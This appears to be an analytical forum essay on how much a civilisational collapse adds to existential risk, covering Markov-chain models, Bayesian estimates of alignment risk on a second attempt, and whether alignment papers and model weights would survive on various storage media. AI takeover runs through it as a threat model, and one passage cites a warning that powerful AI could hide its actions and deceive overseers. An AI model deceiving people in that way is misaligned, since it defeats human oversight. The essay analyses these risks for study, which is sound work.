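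Cooper's models are Markov chains, meaning lists of states with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Civilisation can be preindustrial, industrial, in the time of perils, settled on several planets, or struggling to survive just after an extreme catastrophe. The chain ends at extinction or at an interstellar civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to existential security. One can use the transition probabilities to calculate how likely humanity is to become interstellar from any starting state.

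MacAskill's formula is a very small chain of this kind. When asked whether his work had influenced it, Cooper replied that one of his calculators models MacAskill's concern fairly well if the reader replaces "multiplanetary" with "post-AGI". Cooper's original emphasis was different, since he was mostly concerned with collapses before advanced AI.

He built three versions. In the cyclical version, the transition probabilities stay the same however many times civilisation has collapsed, as in MacAskill's formula for E. The decay version lets the probabilities change with the number of previous collapses. The perils-focused version divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, so that a small disaster can push civilisation back a few years without returning it to farming.

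Cooper illustrates the last version with an economic depression that sets progress back ten years. He supposes that each year in the time of perils carries a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys industrial civilisation. Ten extra years then add about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse before people settle other planets. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent. A depression would have to be 250 times as likely as extinction to matter as much. Cooper calls the numbers a toy example, but a loss of ten years could add to existential risk in this way without anyone having to repeat the alignment of a superintelligence.

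### What each civilisation uses up

The decay version assumes that each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to get. The first rebuilt civilisation might still find some coal, but the next would probably find none worth mining. Every crop needs phosphorus, and farming moves it from concentrated rock into rivers and oceans, where it is very hard to recover. Cooper estimates very roughly that the known phosphate rock would last between 260 and 1,390 years at present rates of use, enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilisations.

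If prospects fall steeply with each collapse, humanity has a limited number of chances, and leaving resources for later attempts matters more than speeding up recovery. A nuclear war that burns cities and stockpiles would then be worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If prospects fall slowly, humanity might have hundreds of chances, and mild but long-lasting damage, such as accumulated toxic metals, would matter more because it would slightly lower the odds on every attempt.

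In a later essay Cooper put the idea into one equation. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and it takes Y years to get through the time of perils, the chance of getting through is (1 − r)^Y. He then supposes that lost resources multiply Y by a factor, which he calls friction, after every collapse. One of his cases has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and 120 years of danger, of which 80 have already passed since 1945. The present civilisation then has a 96 percent chance of getting through. After one collapse, the next civilisation has the following chance:

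| Friction | Years of danger | Chance that the second civilisation gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% |
| 4 | 480 | 62% |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% |

With a friction of 16, the chance falls from 96 percent to 15 percent. Cooper concludes that the collapse would be about 84 percent as bad as extinction, but he admits it's very hard to estimate friction even to within a factor of ten.

The result depends on friction even more than the table shows, because the second civilisation may not be the last. At a friction of 1.4, a third civilisation would have a 79 percent chance of getting through and a fourth would have 71 percent. If people always recovered, the chance that at least one of the second, third and fourth civilisations got through would be 99 percent, so the first collapse would have done little harm to humanity's long-term prospects. At a friction of 16, the third civilisation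 would face some 30,000 years of danger and have almost no chance. At some point between these values, a collapse becomes nearly as bad as extinction rather than just a delay.

Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might have it as easy as this one, because so much refined metal would be left over. Cooper agrees that this would help but thinks the supply would not last. He assumes that each round of recycling loses 5 percent of the metal, so about half would be gone after 13 rounds, or 130 years if a society recycled its machines every ten years. Corrosion would also spread much of the metal into the soil within about 500 years. These figures are also guesses, and the losses would matter less if the collapse were short.

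A larger problem is that the equation lengthens the period of danger but keeps the yearly risk the same. A society short of energy would develop rockets more slowly, but it would probably also be slower to build missiles and engineer diseases. In a forum discussion of this kind of argument, one commenter doubted that much of the risk people create is naturally described as a rate per unit of time. The danger from misalignment, for example, comes mostly from building a superintelligence, so taking 1,920 years to build one doesn't multiply that danger by sixteen. Depleted resources could make the later society more likely to collapse before its attempt, but they would not by themselves make the attempt riskier.

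### What a collapse costs compared with extinction

Cooper also turned the models into calculators that anyone can use. For each state, they give the probability that humanity eventually becomes interstellar. If P is that probability today and P′ is the probability after a collapse, the loss from the collapse is (P − P′) ÷ P of the loss from extinction, which would reduce the probability to zero.

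The table gives results from the more detailed calculator for two scenarios by Cooper and one by David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters. The number in brackets is the loss from the collapse as a share of the loss from extinction.

| Starting point | Cooper, pessimistic | Denkenberger | Cooper, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 38% | 62% | 70% |
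| After a fall to preindustrial technology | 22% (0.44) | 45% (0.27) | 59% (0.17) |
| After a fall to early industrial technology | 25% (0.35) | 57% (0.09) | 69% (0.02) |

Cooper says the pessimistic scenario is closer to his best guess, but warns readers not to rely on any of the figures. His simpler calculator gave 52 percent for today and 23 percent after a fall to preindustrial technology, a loss 0.56 times as large as that from extinction. By the same method, a non-nuclear war between great powers, which only delays technology, causes about 2 percent of the loss from extinction in the pessimistic scenario and 0.15 percent in the optimistic one.

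The corresponding figure from MacAskill's formula is lower than most of these. If humanity has aligned a superintelligence and would otherwise be safe, a setback lowers its chance of a good future from 1 to 1 − E. With p and q at 10 percent, the setback is 11 percent as bad as extinction. The comparison is rough, since Cooper's collapse happens today rather than after alignment. The figures differ mainly because people who start again have an 89 percent chance of eventual success with MacAskill's numbers, but only 22 percent in Cooper's pessimistic scenario, where they must get through several dangerous stages with fewer resources.

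Neither calculator models AI separately. Cooper considered this a limitation and planned to fix it, because he expects AI to behave differently from other threats. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as people have them, whereas advanced AI would probably soon cause extinction, make humanity lastingly secure, or turn out to be just another powerful tool. The calculators are therefore better evidence about how collapse affects the chance of reaching a second attempt than about how dangerous that attempt would be.

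### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, who has published estimates of catastrophic risk on the same forum, objected that repeated collapse hardly matters if even one collapse is extremely unlikely. Leaving aside advanced AI, he puts the chance that nuclear war drives humanity extinct at about 6 in a trillion per year, and the chances for asteroids and supervolcanoes even lower. He considers the risk of a second catastrophe negligible because it would require another unlikely event after the first.

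Cooper answered that his argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. A collapse could leave people exposed to natural disasters for thousands of years, or use up what they need to get beyond today's technology. But Grilo thinks collapses are very unlikely too. He estimates about a 3 in a million chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war will kill half the world's population before 2050, and adds that pandemics don't directly destroy infrastructure.

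If q were 3 in a million and p and p₂ were 10 percent, Sisyphus risk would be about 0.00003 percentage points, some 30,000 times less than in MacAskill's example. But Grilo's estimate can't be used directly as q, because it covers one effect of one kind of war over a few decades and leaves out advanced AI, while MacAskill worries about weapons and diseases that AI has made easier to produce. The objection is stronger against Cooper's case for treating collapses before AI as a major risk.

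Cooper's own inputs are at the other extreme. In the later essay, his highest yearly risk of collapse is 1.6 percent. He bases this on three Cold War near misses: the Cuban missile crisis, for which he uses President Kennedy's estimate of the odds; an incident during that crisis when one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch; and the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov chose not to report. Cooper multiplies rough chances that each would have ended peacefully and finds a 35 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945. That equals a yearly risk of 1.3 percent over 80 years, which he raises to 1.6 percent to allow for other incidents and weapons. But this is the probability of a nuclear war, and civilisation might survive many such wars. Much of the gap between Cooper's and Grilo's estimates comes from the step from nuclear war to collapse.

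They also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Cooper distrusts exact probabilities for events that have never happened. Grilo replied that his upper estimates are nearly as low, because an average estimate of 1 in 10 billion leaves at most a 10 percent chance that the true figure is above 1 in 1 billion. That is correct, but even a small chance of a much higher risk can greatly raise a tiny average. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to a model in which the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 has an average of at least 1 in 100,000, whatever the other models imply. To reach Grilo's numbers, a person must be almost certain that the more pessimistic models are all wrong.

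### When the danger continues

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of future existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing the risk now, because surviving this century is worth less if humanity will probably not survive the next few.

His simplest model gives each future century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

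v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If v is the value of one century, the future is worth 4v at a risk of 20 percent per century and 999v at 0.1 percent. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v if the risk was 20 percent, and from 49v to 49.5v if it was 2 percent. The gain is 0.5v in both cases, and in general cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f · v, whatever the risk r per century. But a cut of one percentage point gains less when the risk is higher: 0.05v at 20 percent, compared with 0.5v at 2 percent.

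Even a lasting improvement has limited value. If the risk starts at 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of the value of one century. The gains are larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but pessimism about the risk then reduces them even more.

Thorstad finds one way that a pessimist about existential risk can still place a high value on reducing it, which is to believe that the time of perils will be short. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20 percent per century during that period and much lower afterwards.

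| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will be short. He thinks none of the three usual reasons for expecting safety (greater wisdom, growing wealth and settlements in space) would lower the risk far enough or soon enough. He set aside catastrophes short of extinction and the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, both of which are central here. His argument appeared again in *High risk, low reward* (2023), published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

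The table can still be used to see what a collapse would do. If a collapse and a second attempt stretched the dangerous centuries from two to five, the value of reducing risk today would fall by about half. (Centuries of farming in between would hardly count, because farmers can't build the weapons that make the period dangerous.)

One reply is that nobody knows the later risk, and the lowest estimates contribute most to the average value of the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes this point about the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, Thorstad's simplest model makes the future worth about 10 centuries, and at a tenth of that rate about 100. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect about 55. A constant risk of about 0.018 percent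 a year, which is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's, would give the same value. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of the most favourable case in the table is worth 16v, even if the other 90 percent adds almost nothing. Uncertainty about the time of perils therefore weakens Thorstad's conclusion, but not for someone who is confident that risk will stay high.

The same effect appears in MacAskill's model for work that makes only the first attempt safer. Each percentage point removed from the first attempt's risk lowers the eventual risk by 1 − qE percentage points, because a civilisation that survives the first attempt may still collapse later and then fail. The work keeps 99 percent of its value if p and q are both 10 percent, but only two-thirds if both are 50 percent.

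## What surviving the first attempt says about the second

In the simple model, the second attempt has the same risk as the first. A commenter on MacAskill's essay objected that people can mean two things by a 10 percent risk. They may think alignment fails one time in ten whenever anyone tries it. Or they may think it either always works or never works, and be 90 percent confident that it always works. On the second view, a second attempt adds no risk from misalignment, because humanity reaches it only if the first one succeeded.

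### Chance and ignorance

The commenter compared a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Someone who doesn't know which type the second coin is will give either coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss. If both land heads, the fair coin still has an even chance of landing tails next time, but the other must have two heads and will land heads again. The commenter called the fair coin's kind of risk "chancy" and the other coin's "merely uncertain", and suggested that the risk in alignment might be the second kind. Perhaps enough data can align any system by brute force, and we just don't know that yet.

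Suppose 1,000 civilisations each put their risk at 10 percent. If each attempt is like rolling a ten-sided die, 100 of them fail at the first attempt, and 90 more fail if the other 900 all collapse and try again. If alignment is instead impossible for 100 of the civilisations and certain to work for the rest, 100 still fail at the first attempt, but none fail at the second. With a 10 percent chance of a setback, MacAskill's formula adds 0.9 percentage points of risk in both cases, but it should add nothing in the second case.

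If alignment is easy, it is easy even for survivors who have never heard of the first attempt.

### Beliefs between the two extremes

Another participant called the distinction a key point but added that many cases fall in between. People often divide their belief among several possible levels of risk. Someone might think the risk of failure is probably about 2 percent but could be 40 percent. A success makes the low figure more likely without ruling out the high one.

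A Beta distribution makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. It describes uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, a and b, which behave like counts of past failures and past successes. The expected risk is a ÷ (a + b). A further success adds 1 to b, so the expected risk at the second attempt is

a ÷ (a + b + 1)

The table compares five beliefs, all with a 10 percent risk for the first attempt. The last column gives the added risk if the chance of a setback is also 10 percent. All the numbers are illustrative.

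| Belief about the risk | Credence that it is below 1% | Credence that it is 1–50% | Credence that it is above 50% | Expected risk after one success | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% every time | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Beta (1, 9) | 9% | 91% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0.82 |
| Beta (0.1, 0.9) | 62% | 30% | 8% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Beta (0.01, 0.09) | 86% | 4% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.08 |
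| Always works or never works | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0 |

Someone with the second belief is about as sure of the risk as if they had already watched ten attempts, so one more success changes their estimate only a little. For someone with the third belief, a single success halves the expected risk.

The same pattern holds for any distribution. If the mean is m and the variance is v, the expected risk after one success is m − v ÷ (1 − m), so a wider spread of credence means the second attempt adds less risk. People who agree that the first attempt has a 10 percent risk can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about Sisyphus risk.

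The disagreement can be even larger when the first risk is higher. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky of the AI company Anthropic gave roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. If those odds mean a 50 percent risk on each attempt, a 10 percent chance of a setback adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but it adds nothing if they mean that the problem is equally likely to be trivial or hopeless.

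*Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum post, described AI risk as a distribution by combining many synthetic forecasts, and reported a geometric mean of about 1.6 percent. A commenter objected that this is the wrong average for combining different worlds we might live in. The objection is right for the calculation here. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, the chance of failing the first attempt is the arithmetic mean, 25.5 percent, while the geometric mean is about 7 percent. After one success, the expected risk for the second attempt is about 17 percent.

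### How much experts have changed their minds

Experts' estimates have changed enough recently to suggest that a good deal of the risk they report reflects their ignorance. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming that nobody makes further progress on alignment. The month before, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough.

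Dalrymple's estimate fell by a factor of about seven, to 5–8 percent, partly because current models seemed more aligned than he had expected. Much of his earlier figure must have been doubt about what kind of problem alignment is, since people who know that a die is fair don't change their estimate of the chance of a six after watching a few throws. We can't tell from this drop how much of the 5–8 percent is also doubt.

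Other experts are more worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, says that people are still working on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help oversee AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses serious concern about later ones.

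A successful first attempt would supply some of the decisive evidence that is still missing, and might change these estimates more than anything researchers have learned from today's models.

### Does the objection also lower the value of work today?

MacAskill accepted that a second attempt should be less risky than his model implies, but replied that the objection also counts against alignment work done now. If an AI takeover is very likely or very unlikely, and people can't change that, the work achieves nothing. Anyone deciding what to do should therefore concentrate on the scenarios in between, where a second attempt is still dangerous.

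A small example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that alignment is certain to work, a 5 percent chance that it is certain to fail, and a 10 percent chance that each attempt has even odds. The first attempt then has a 10 percent risk of failure, but alignment work can reduce only the five points that come from the even-odds case. If the first attempt succeeds, the probability of the even-odds case falls from 10 percent to 5.6 percent, so a second attempt has a 2.8 percent risk of failure. A 10 percent chance of a setback after a successful first attempt therefore adds 0.25 points to the total risk.

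That is much less than the 0.9 points in the simple model. But it is 5 percent of the risk that alignment work could remove, compared with 9 percent in the simple model if work could remove all the risk there. In general, if each attempt in the middle world fails with probability r, the added risk is q(1 − r) times the risk that work can change, whatever credence the middle world is given. MacAskill's reply therefore succeeds when the choice is between making the first attempt safer and preventing a later collapse.

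It doesn't help with other comparisons. A donor choosing between preventing a recoverable collapse and preventing an extinction-level pandemic needs to know how bad the collapse would be. In the example, the collapse leads to a 2.8 percent risk of existential catastrophe rather than 10 percent, so preventing it is worth less than a third as much as it would be at the higher risk. Another commenter objected to calling a world uninteresting if its risk from AI is low and can't be changed, since other catastrophes would then be the main threats to a good future.

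MacAskill thinks the risk from engineered pandemics is more a matter of chance than of ignorance, so distinguishing between the two makes that risk comparatively more important. If Ord's 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics were pure chance and his 10 percent for AI were pure ignorance, a civilisation that had to repeat the time of perils would face the 3.3 percent again but none of the risk from AI.

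### When more effort would change the result

The reply also leaves out a case in which effort matters but luck doesn't. Alignment might work reliably once people have done enough research, though nobody knows in advance how much is enough. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* proposed something close to this, spreading one's credence over successive doublings of total quality-adjusted effort.

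Suppose the first society has a 90 percent probability of doing enough research, and each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points. Doubling the research before the first attempt would then halve the risk of failure, from 10 percent to 5. The extra research is therefore valuable even though chance plays no part in the outcome. If the first attempt succeeds, a later society that does the same amount of research on the same problem is certain to succeed too.

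But the later society may put in less effort, perhaps only a quarter as much. If that smaller effort had an 80 percent chance of being enough before the first attempt, the first success raises the chance slightly. It rules out the 10 percent of cases in which even the larger effort fails, and the smaller effort is enough in 80 of the remaining 90. The second attempt therefore has an 11 percent risk of failure, slightly more than the first. The first success shows that the full effort was enough, but not that half or a quarter of it would have been.

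Preserved alignment research matters more in this case than in any in the table, because the outcome depends on the total amount of research, and usable papers from the first society add to it. In the example, recovering all of that society's research would lower the risk of the second attempt from 11 percent to zero. If alignment is trivial, the later society doesn't need the old papers, and if each attempt is partly a matter of luck, the papers may help only a little.

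Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He was writing about the first attempt, but if he is right, a success that took great effort is little reason to expect another from a society that tries less hard.

Success after little effort would be more encouraging. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields working on the problem hardly grow. If humanity did avoid one that way, the descendants of a collapse's survivors probably wouldn't need to do much alignment work either, unless the first society had been lucky.

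### What a success would be evidence of

The Beta calculation assumes that both attempts face the same unknown risk, so it leaves out some of the ways luck can affect the outcome. Engineers align the particular systems they have, not superintelligence in general, and those systems depend on earlier choices and on the cost of computing.

The last few years show how much those choices matter. In 2019, developers mainly trained AI by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. At the time, leading researchers debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Developers then turned to training models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models learned a good deal about human values from it. Garriga-Alonso gives this as one reason for his optimism. If such a system led to an aligned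 superintelligence, that success would be much weaker evidence about a superintelligence trained mainly by trial and error.

*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that earlier choices and the cost of computing will limit developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs, so the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of today's models. A later society might start with different designs, which could be easier or harder to align, since *How difficult is AI Alignment?* lists a system's architecture among the influences on alignment difficulty.

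Whether alignment succeeds also depends on circumstances outside the AI system. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, learn from their mistakes and still be all right. He thinks they can do this because a new model needs a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next is smooth. A success under those conditions would be weak evidence about an attempt in which capabilities jumped suddenly or the institutions overseeing the work were worse.

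To allow for this, suppose there is an even chance that the second attempt is the same problem, and that otherwise the first success is no evidence about it. Under the Beta (0.1, 0.9) belief, one success lowers the expected risk from 10 percent to 5 if the problem is the same, and leaves it at 10 if not. The expected risk is then 7.5 percent, and the added risk is 0.68 percentage points instead of 0.45. Someone who doubts that the two attempts have much in common should stay close to MacAskill's original figure, even if they think alignment either reliably works or reliably fails.

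The first attempt may also have only seemed to succeed. Amodei warns that AI systems will have many more ways of hiding their actions and deceiving people once they are more powerful than humans. A war might destroy a misaligned superintelligence before it had acted against anyone. The survivors would then have come through the first attempt without existential catastrophe, even though nobody had solved alignment.

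### Collapses without a success

If the collapse comes from a failed AI takeover, the first attempt is evidence that the second is riskier than previously thought. If the 10 percent is the chance that alignment fails, and it does fail but people stop the AI systems in time, the failure adds 1 to a instead of b. This raises the expected risk of another failure most under the same beliefs for which a success lowers it most. The risk rises to 18 percent for the Beta (1, 9) belief, 55 percent for (0.1, 0.9) and 92 percent for (0.01, 0.09).

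A collapse before the first attempt gives no evidence of either kind. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence or failed to, so the expected risk is still 10 percent for all five beliefs in the table. The later society might inherit records of fairly well-behaved models from the 2020s, but those records already inform today's estimates. They also don't settle how well the methods will work on systems more capable than people, which is what Leike and Greenblatt worry about. The objection therefore gives no reason to expect that society's attempt to be easier, and alignment research that reached it would still have the full original risk to reduce.

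## Whether the records and trained models would survive

Alignment research can lower the risk of a later attempt only if the people making that attempt have access to it. MacAskill describes two extremes. In the optimistic one, the later society inherits a fairly complete account of how to align advanced AI, and perhaps copies of aligned systems. In the pessimistic one, nearly all of it is lost, including the weights, the code and the researchers' skill. He expects something close to the pessimistic extreme unless people prepare for a collapse.

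Papers, code and model weights could fare very differently. Anyone who knows the language and the subject can use a paper, on a screen or in print. A programmer can also learn from printed code, but running it takes a computer and a good deal of other software. Model weights are numbers, useful only to people who have computers powerful enough to run the model and a description of how to arrange them. Researchers around the world also have their own copies of published papers, whereas a company that keeps its weights secret may hold them in only a few places.

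### How storage fails without power

Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. MacAskill writes that consumer drives may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard disks store data magnetically, which lasts longer, but their moving parts deteriorate. A technician may need a clean room to safely spin up a disk that has sat unused for decades.

Published lifetimes are hardly more precise than MacAskill's. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) reports that magnetic tape and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades. In *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the operational lifetime of hard disks and solid-state drives at several decades. That doesn't contradict MacAskill, because a drive in operation has power and an owner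 who notices when it starts to fail.

Computers also fail over time as capacitors dry out, solder joints crack and chips degrade. Data centres need cooling, fire suppression and regular repairs, and some high-end systems won't work until they connect to a licensing server. A disk could therefore outlast every machine able to read it. MacAskill thinks a future civilisation would have very little chance of switching an old aligned AI back on without first reinventing much of the chip and software industry.

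One commenter on his essay was more hopeful, arguing that recovery might take less than a century and that hard drives could keep working that long, especially drives built for extreme conditions. The published lifetimes don't support this for ordinary drives. A century is also the shortest setback that MacAskill's definition allows, and Rodriguez's best guess for recovery ran up to 3,700 years.

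### Paper, film and glass

Other media last much longer. The table's figures for CDs, paper and the Arctic World Archive come from a plan for preserving alignment research posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its author described it as a shallow investigation. The figures for solid-state drives, microfilm and GitHub's archive come from MacAskill.

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | What people need to read it |
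|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive without power | A few years | A compatible computer |
| Hard disk or magnetic tape | A few years to decades | A working drive and a computer |
| CD | Perhaps 50 years in good conditions | A CD drive and a computer |
| Paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Daylight |
| Microfilm | Centuries in decent conditions | A lens and a light |
| Archival film in the GitHub Arctic Code Vault | 500–1,000 years (intended) | A film scanner and a computer |
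| Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | A film scanner and a computer |
| Glass (Project Silica) | More than 10,000 years | A microscope, a camera and decoding software |

The glass has the best evidence behind it. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (*Nature*, 2026) reports fitting 4.8 terabytes into a piece 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. At the reported speed of 25.6 megabits per second, one laser beam would take about 17 days to fill it.

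Nobody has watched the glass for 10,000 years, of course. The team heated samples to make the marks fade faster and calculated the lifetime from the results. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, describes the method as partly based on the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical or physical change to temperature:

rate = A · e^(−E ÷ kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and E are constants that depend on the material. Researchers can estimate A and E by measuring the rate at several high temperatures, and then calculate the rate at lower ones. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia (2026), the results suggest that the data would remain readable for up to 10,000 years at 290°C, and longer at room temperature.

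According to the same summary, the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. These are probably bigger dangers than heat for a plate in a damp ruin, so 10,000 years is a better estimate of how long the marks inside the glass would last than of how long an abandoned archive would survive.

The technology is close to practical use but not yet a product. The team can now write in borosilicate glass, which Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes as the ordinary glass in kitchen cookware. This glass is cheaper, a plate of it holds 2 terabytes, and its reader needs one camera instead of three. Black reports that the research project ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to commercial use.

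MacAskill objects that survivors of a collapse are unlikely to have the microscopes and machine-learning software needed to read such media. He is right, but alignment papers matter most to the survivors' descendants who are about to build advanced AI, and they will have microscopes, cameras, computers and a good knowledge of machine learning. They will struggle more to find the glass, recognise that it holds data and work out how the data is encoded. A few printed pages kept with each plate would help with the last two.

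Li and colleagues have made a format that is easier to decipher. They etch QR codes (the square barcodes that phones scan) into the surface of a glass disc, where an ordinary optical microscope can photograph them. Software then sharpens the images and fills in the squares, because often only the outlines are visible. Li and colleagues estimate that a disc would hold 2.85 gigabytes. That is about 1,200 printed books, based on Nature Asia's comparison of a 4.8-terabyte Silica plate to about two million books.

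Storing 1,200 books this way is slow. A code of 53 by 53 squares, which holds at most 2,809 bits (351 bytes), took 33 seconds to write. At that speed, one machine would need more than eight years to fill a disc. The slow speed hardly matters for a few hundred essential pages.

### Copying and repair

A second commenter thought MacAskill had underrated digital storage because he looked at single devices. Copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so people can keep copying the data from one device to the next indefinitely. The commenter compared this to DNA, which outlasts every person who carries it. The data would be lost only if a catastrophe left people unable to make computers and flash drives for so long that all the existing ones failed.

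*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a much stronger version of this argument. It concludes that an institution run by advanced AI could feasibly store the information needed to preserve its goals for millions of years. If a system keeps several copies of its data and uses the majority version, the chance that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with less extra storage. Earthquakes and fires can destroy whole data centres, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places and replace any that were damaged or destroyed.

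Replacement does most of the work over long periods. Suppose there are ten copies and each has an even chance of failing in any decade. If nobody repairs them, the chance that at least one lasts 200 years is about 1 in 100,000. If somebody replaces the failed copies every ten years, the data disappear only if all ten fail in the same decade, and the chance of keeping them for 200 years is 98 percent. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently.)

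A collapse undermines both assumptions because it can stop the repairs and damage many copies at once. If each decade also brings a 5 percent chance of an event that destroys every copy, the chance of keeping the data for 200 years falls to 35 percent even with repairs, and adding more copies can't raise it above 36 percent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy all the copies. Nuclear war is such a catastrophe, and a movement that banned AI might destroy the copies on purpose.

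*Will we ever solve the problem of losing data* (2026), from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, covers data loss without a civilisational collapse. It lists ways in which many copies can vanish together: one administrator controls them all, one government orders their destruction, one flawed batch of media decays, or one source of funding ends. The remedy is to keep copies with different weaknesses and repair the ones that break. A worldwide network of libraries already does this for objects ranging from medieval copies of Magna Carta to government datasets.

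Longreads' *Century-Scale Storage* (2024) describes how Maxwell Neely-Cohen compared hard drives, tapes, the cloud and even rocks and walls as ways to store something for 100 years, and asked which systems would inspire people to look after them. Getting people to look after it could be a serious problem for alignment research. Survivors would have good reasons to recopy a book about wells or vaccines, but little reason to recopy a paper about training language models, which could be of no practical use for generations. Books are cheap and easy to read, as one commenter pointed out, but a book that lasts 500 years won't survive a recovery of 3,700 years unless someone recopies it.

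A durable archive that nobody has to maintain is more valuable for alignment papers than for most other knowledge. If the collapse were short and left some regions with working computers, ordinary copying would probably be enough to preserve the papers.

### Would later historians recover the rest?

Another commenter thought the main argument for optimism was how hard people would try to recover the records. Historians today would be fascinated by an earlier civilisation more advanced than ours. Investors and scientists would have an even stronger motive, because knowing which technologies had worked, and when, would give them a great advantage. Early investors in the internet or AI, for example, would have needed much less luck if they had found the records of a society that already had both. By the time the new society was close to advanced AI, it would also have the technology for difficult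 recoveries, such as reading old hard drives.

Better deciphering skills would help with data that still exist in some physical form. A disk with a seized motor may still carry magnetised data, and a later laboratory could build an instrument to read them. Better skills wouldn't help with a solid-state drive whose charge has leaked away or with records that burned. Because these skills would improve as the remains decayed, the most capable historians might have little left to read.

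They would also have to look for the alignment records. If they were searching for commercial advantage, they would probably pay more attention to how to build AI than to how to align it, though researchers often put both in the same paper or on the same disk.

Even so, the commenter's argument is a reason to think a total loss of papers is less likely than MacAskill suggests. Thousands of researchers own copies, some of them on paper, and historians would need to find only one. MacAskill's view that even broad alignment techniques would very probably disappear seems too pessimistic for a recovery that takes one or two centuries. It is more plausible for a recovery that takes several thousand years, or for unpublished laboratory notes stored only on a company's servers.

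### Trained models

A large enough piece of glass could preserve a trained model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need 2 terabytes, which is the capacity of one of Microsoft's borosilicate glass plates. The same data would fill more than 800,000 printed books, based on Nature Asia's comparison, so paper is not a realistic option.

The later society might not need to revive the old machines, as MacAskill assumes. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so engineers with a full description of the network could write new software for their own chips. But they would need computers roughly as powerful as the ones that ran the original, and by then they might be able to train a similar system themselves. They would also have to decide whether to trust a stored AI whose makers had been dead for centuries.

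In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It will also interview each model it retires and preserve the transcripts, together with a report on how people used the model.

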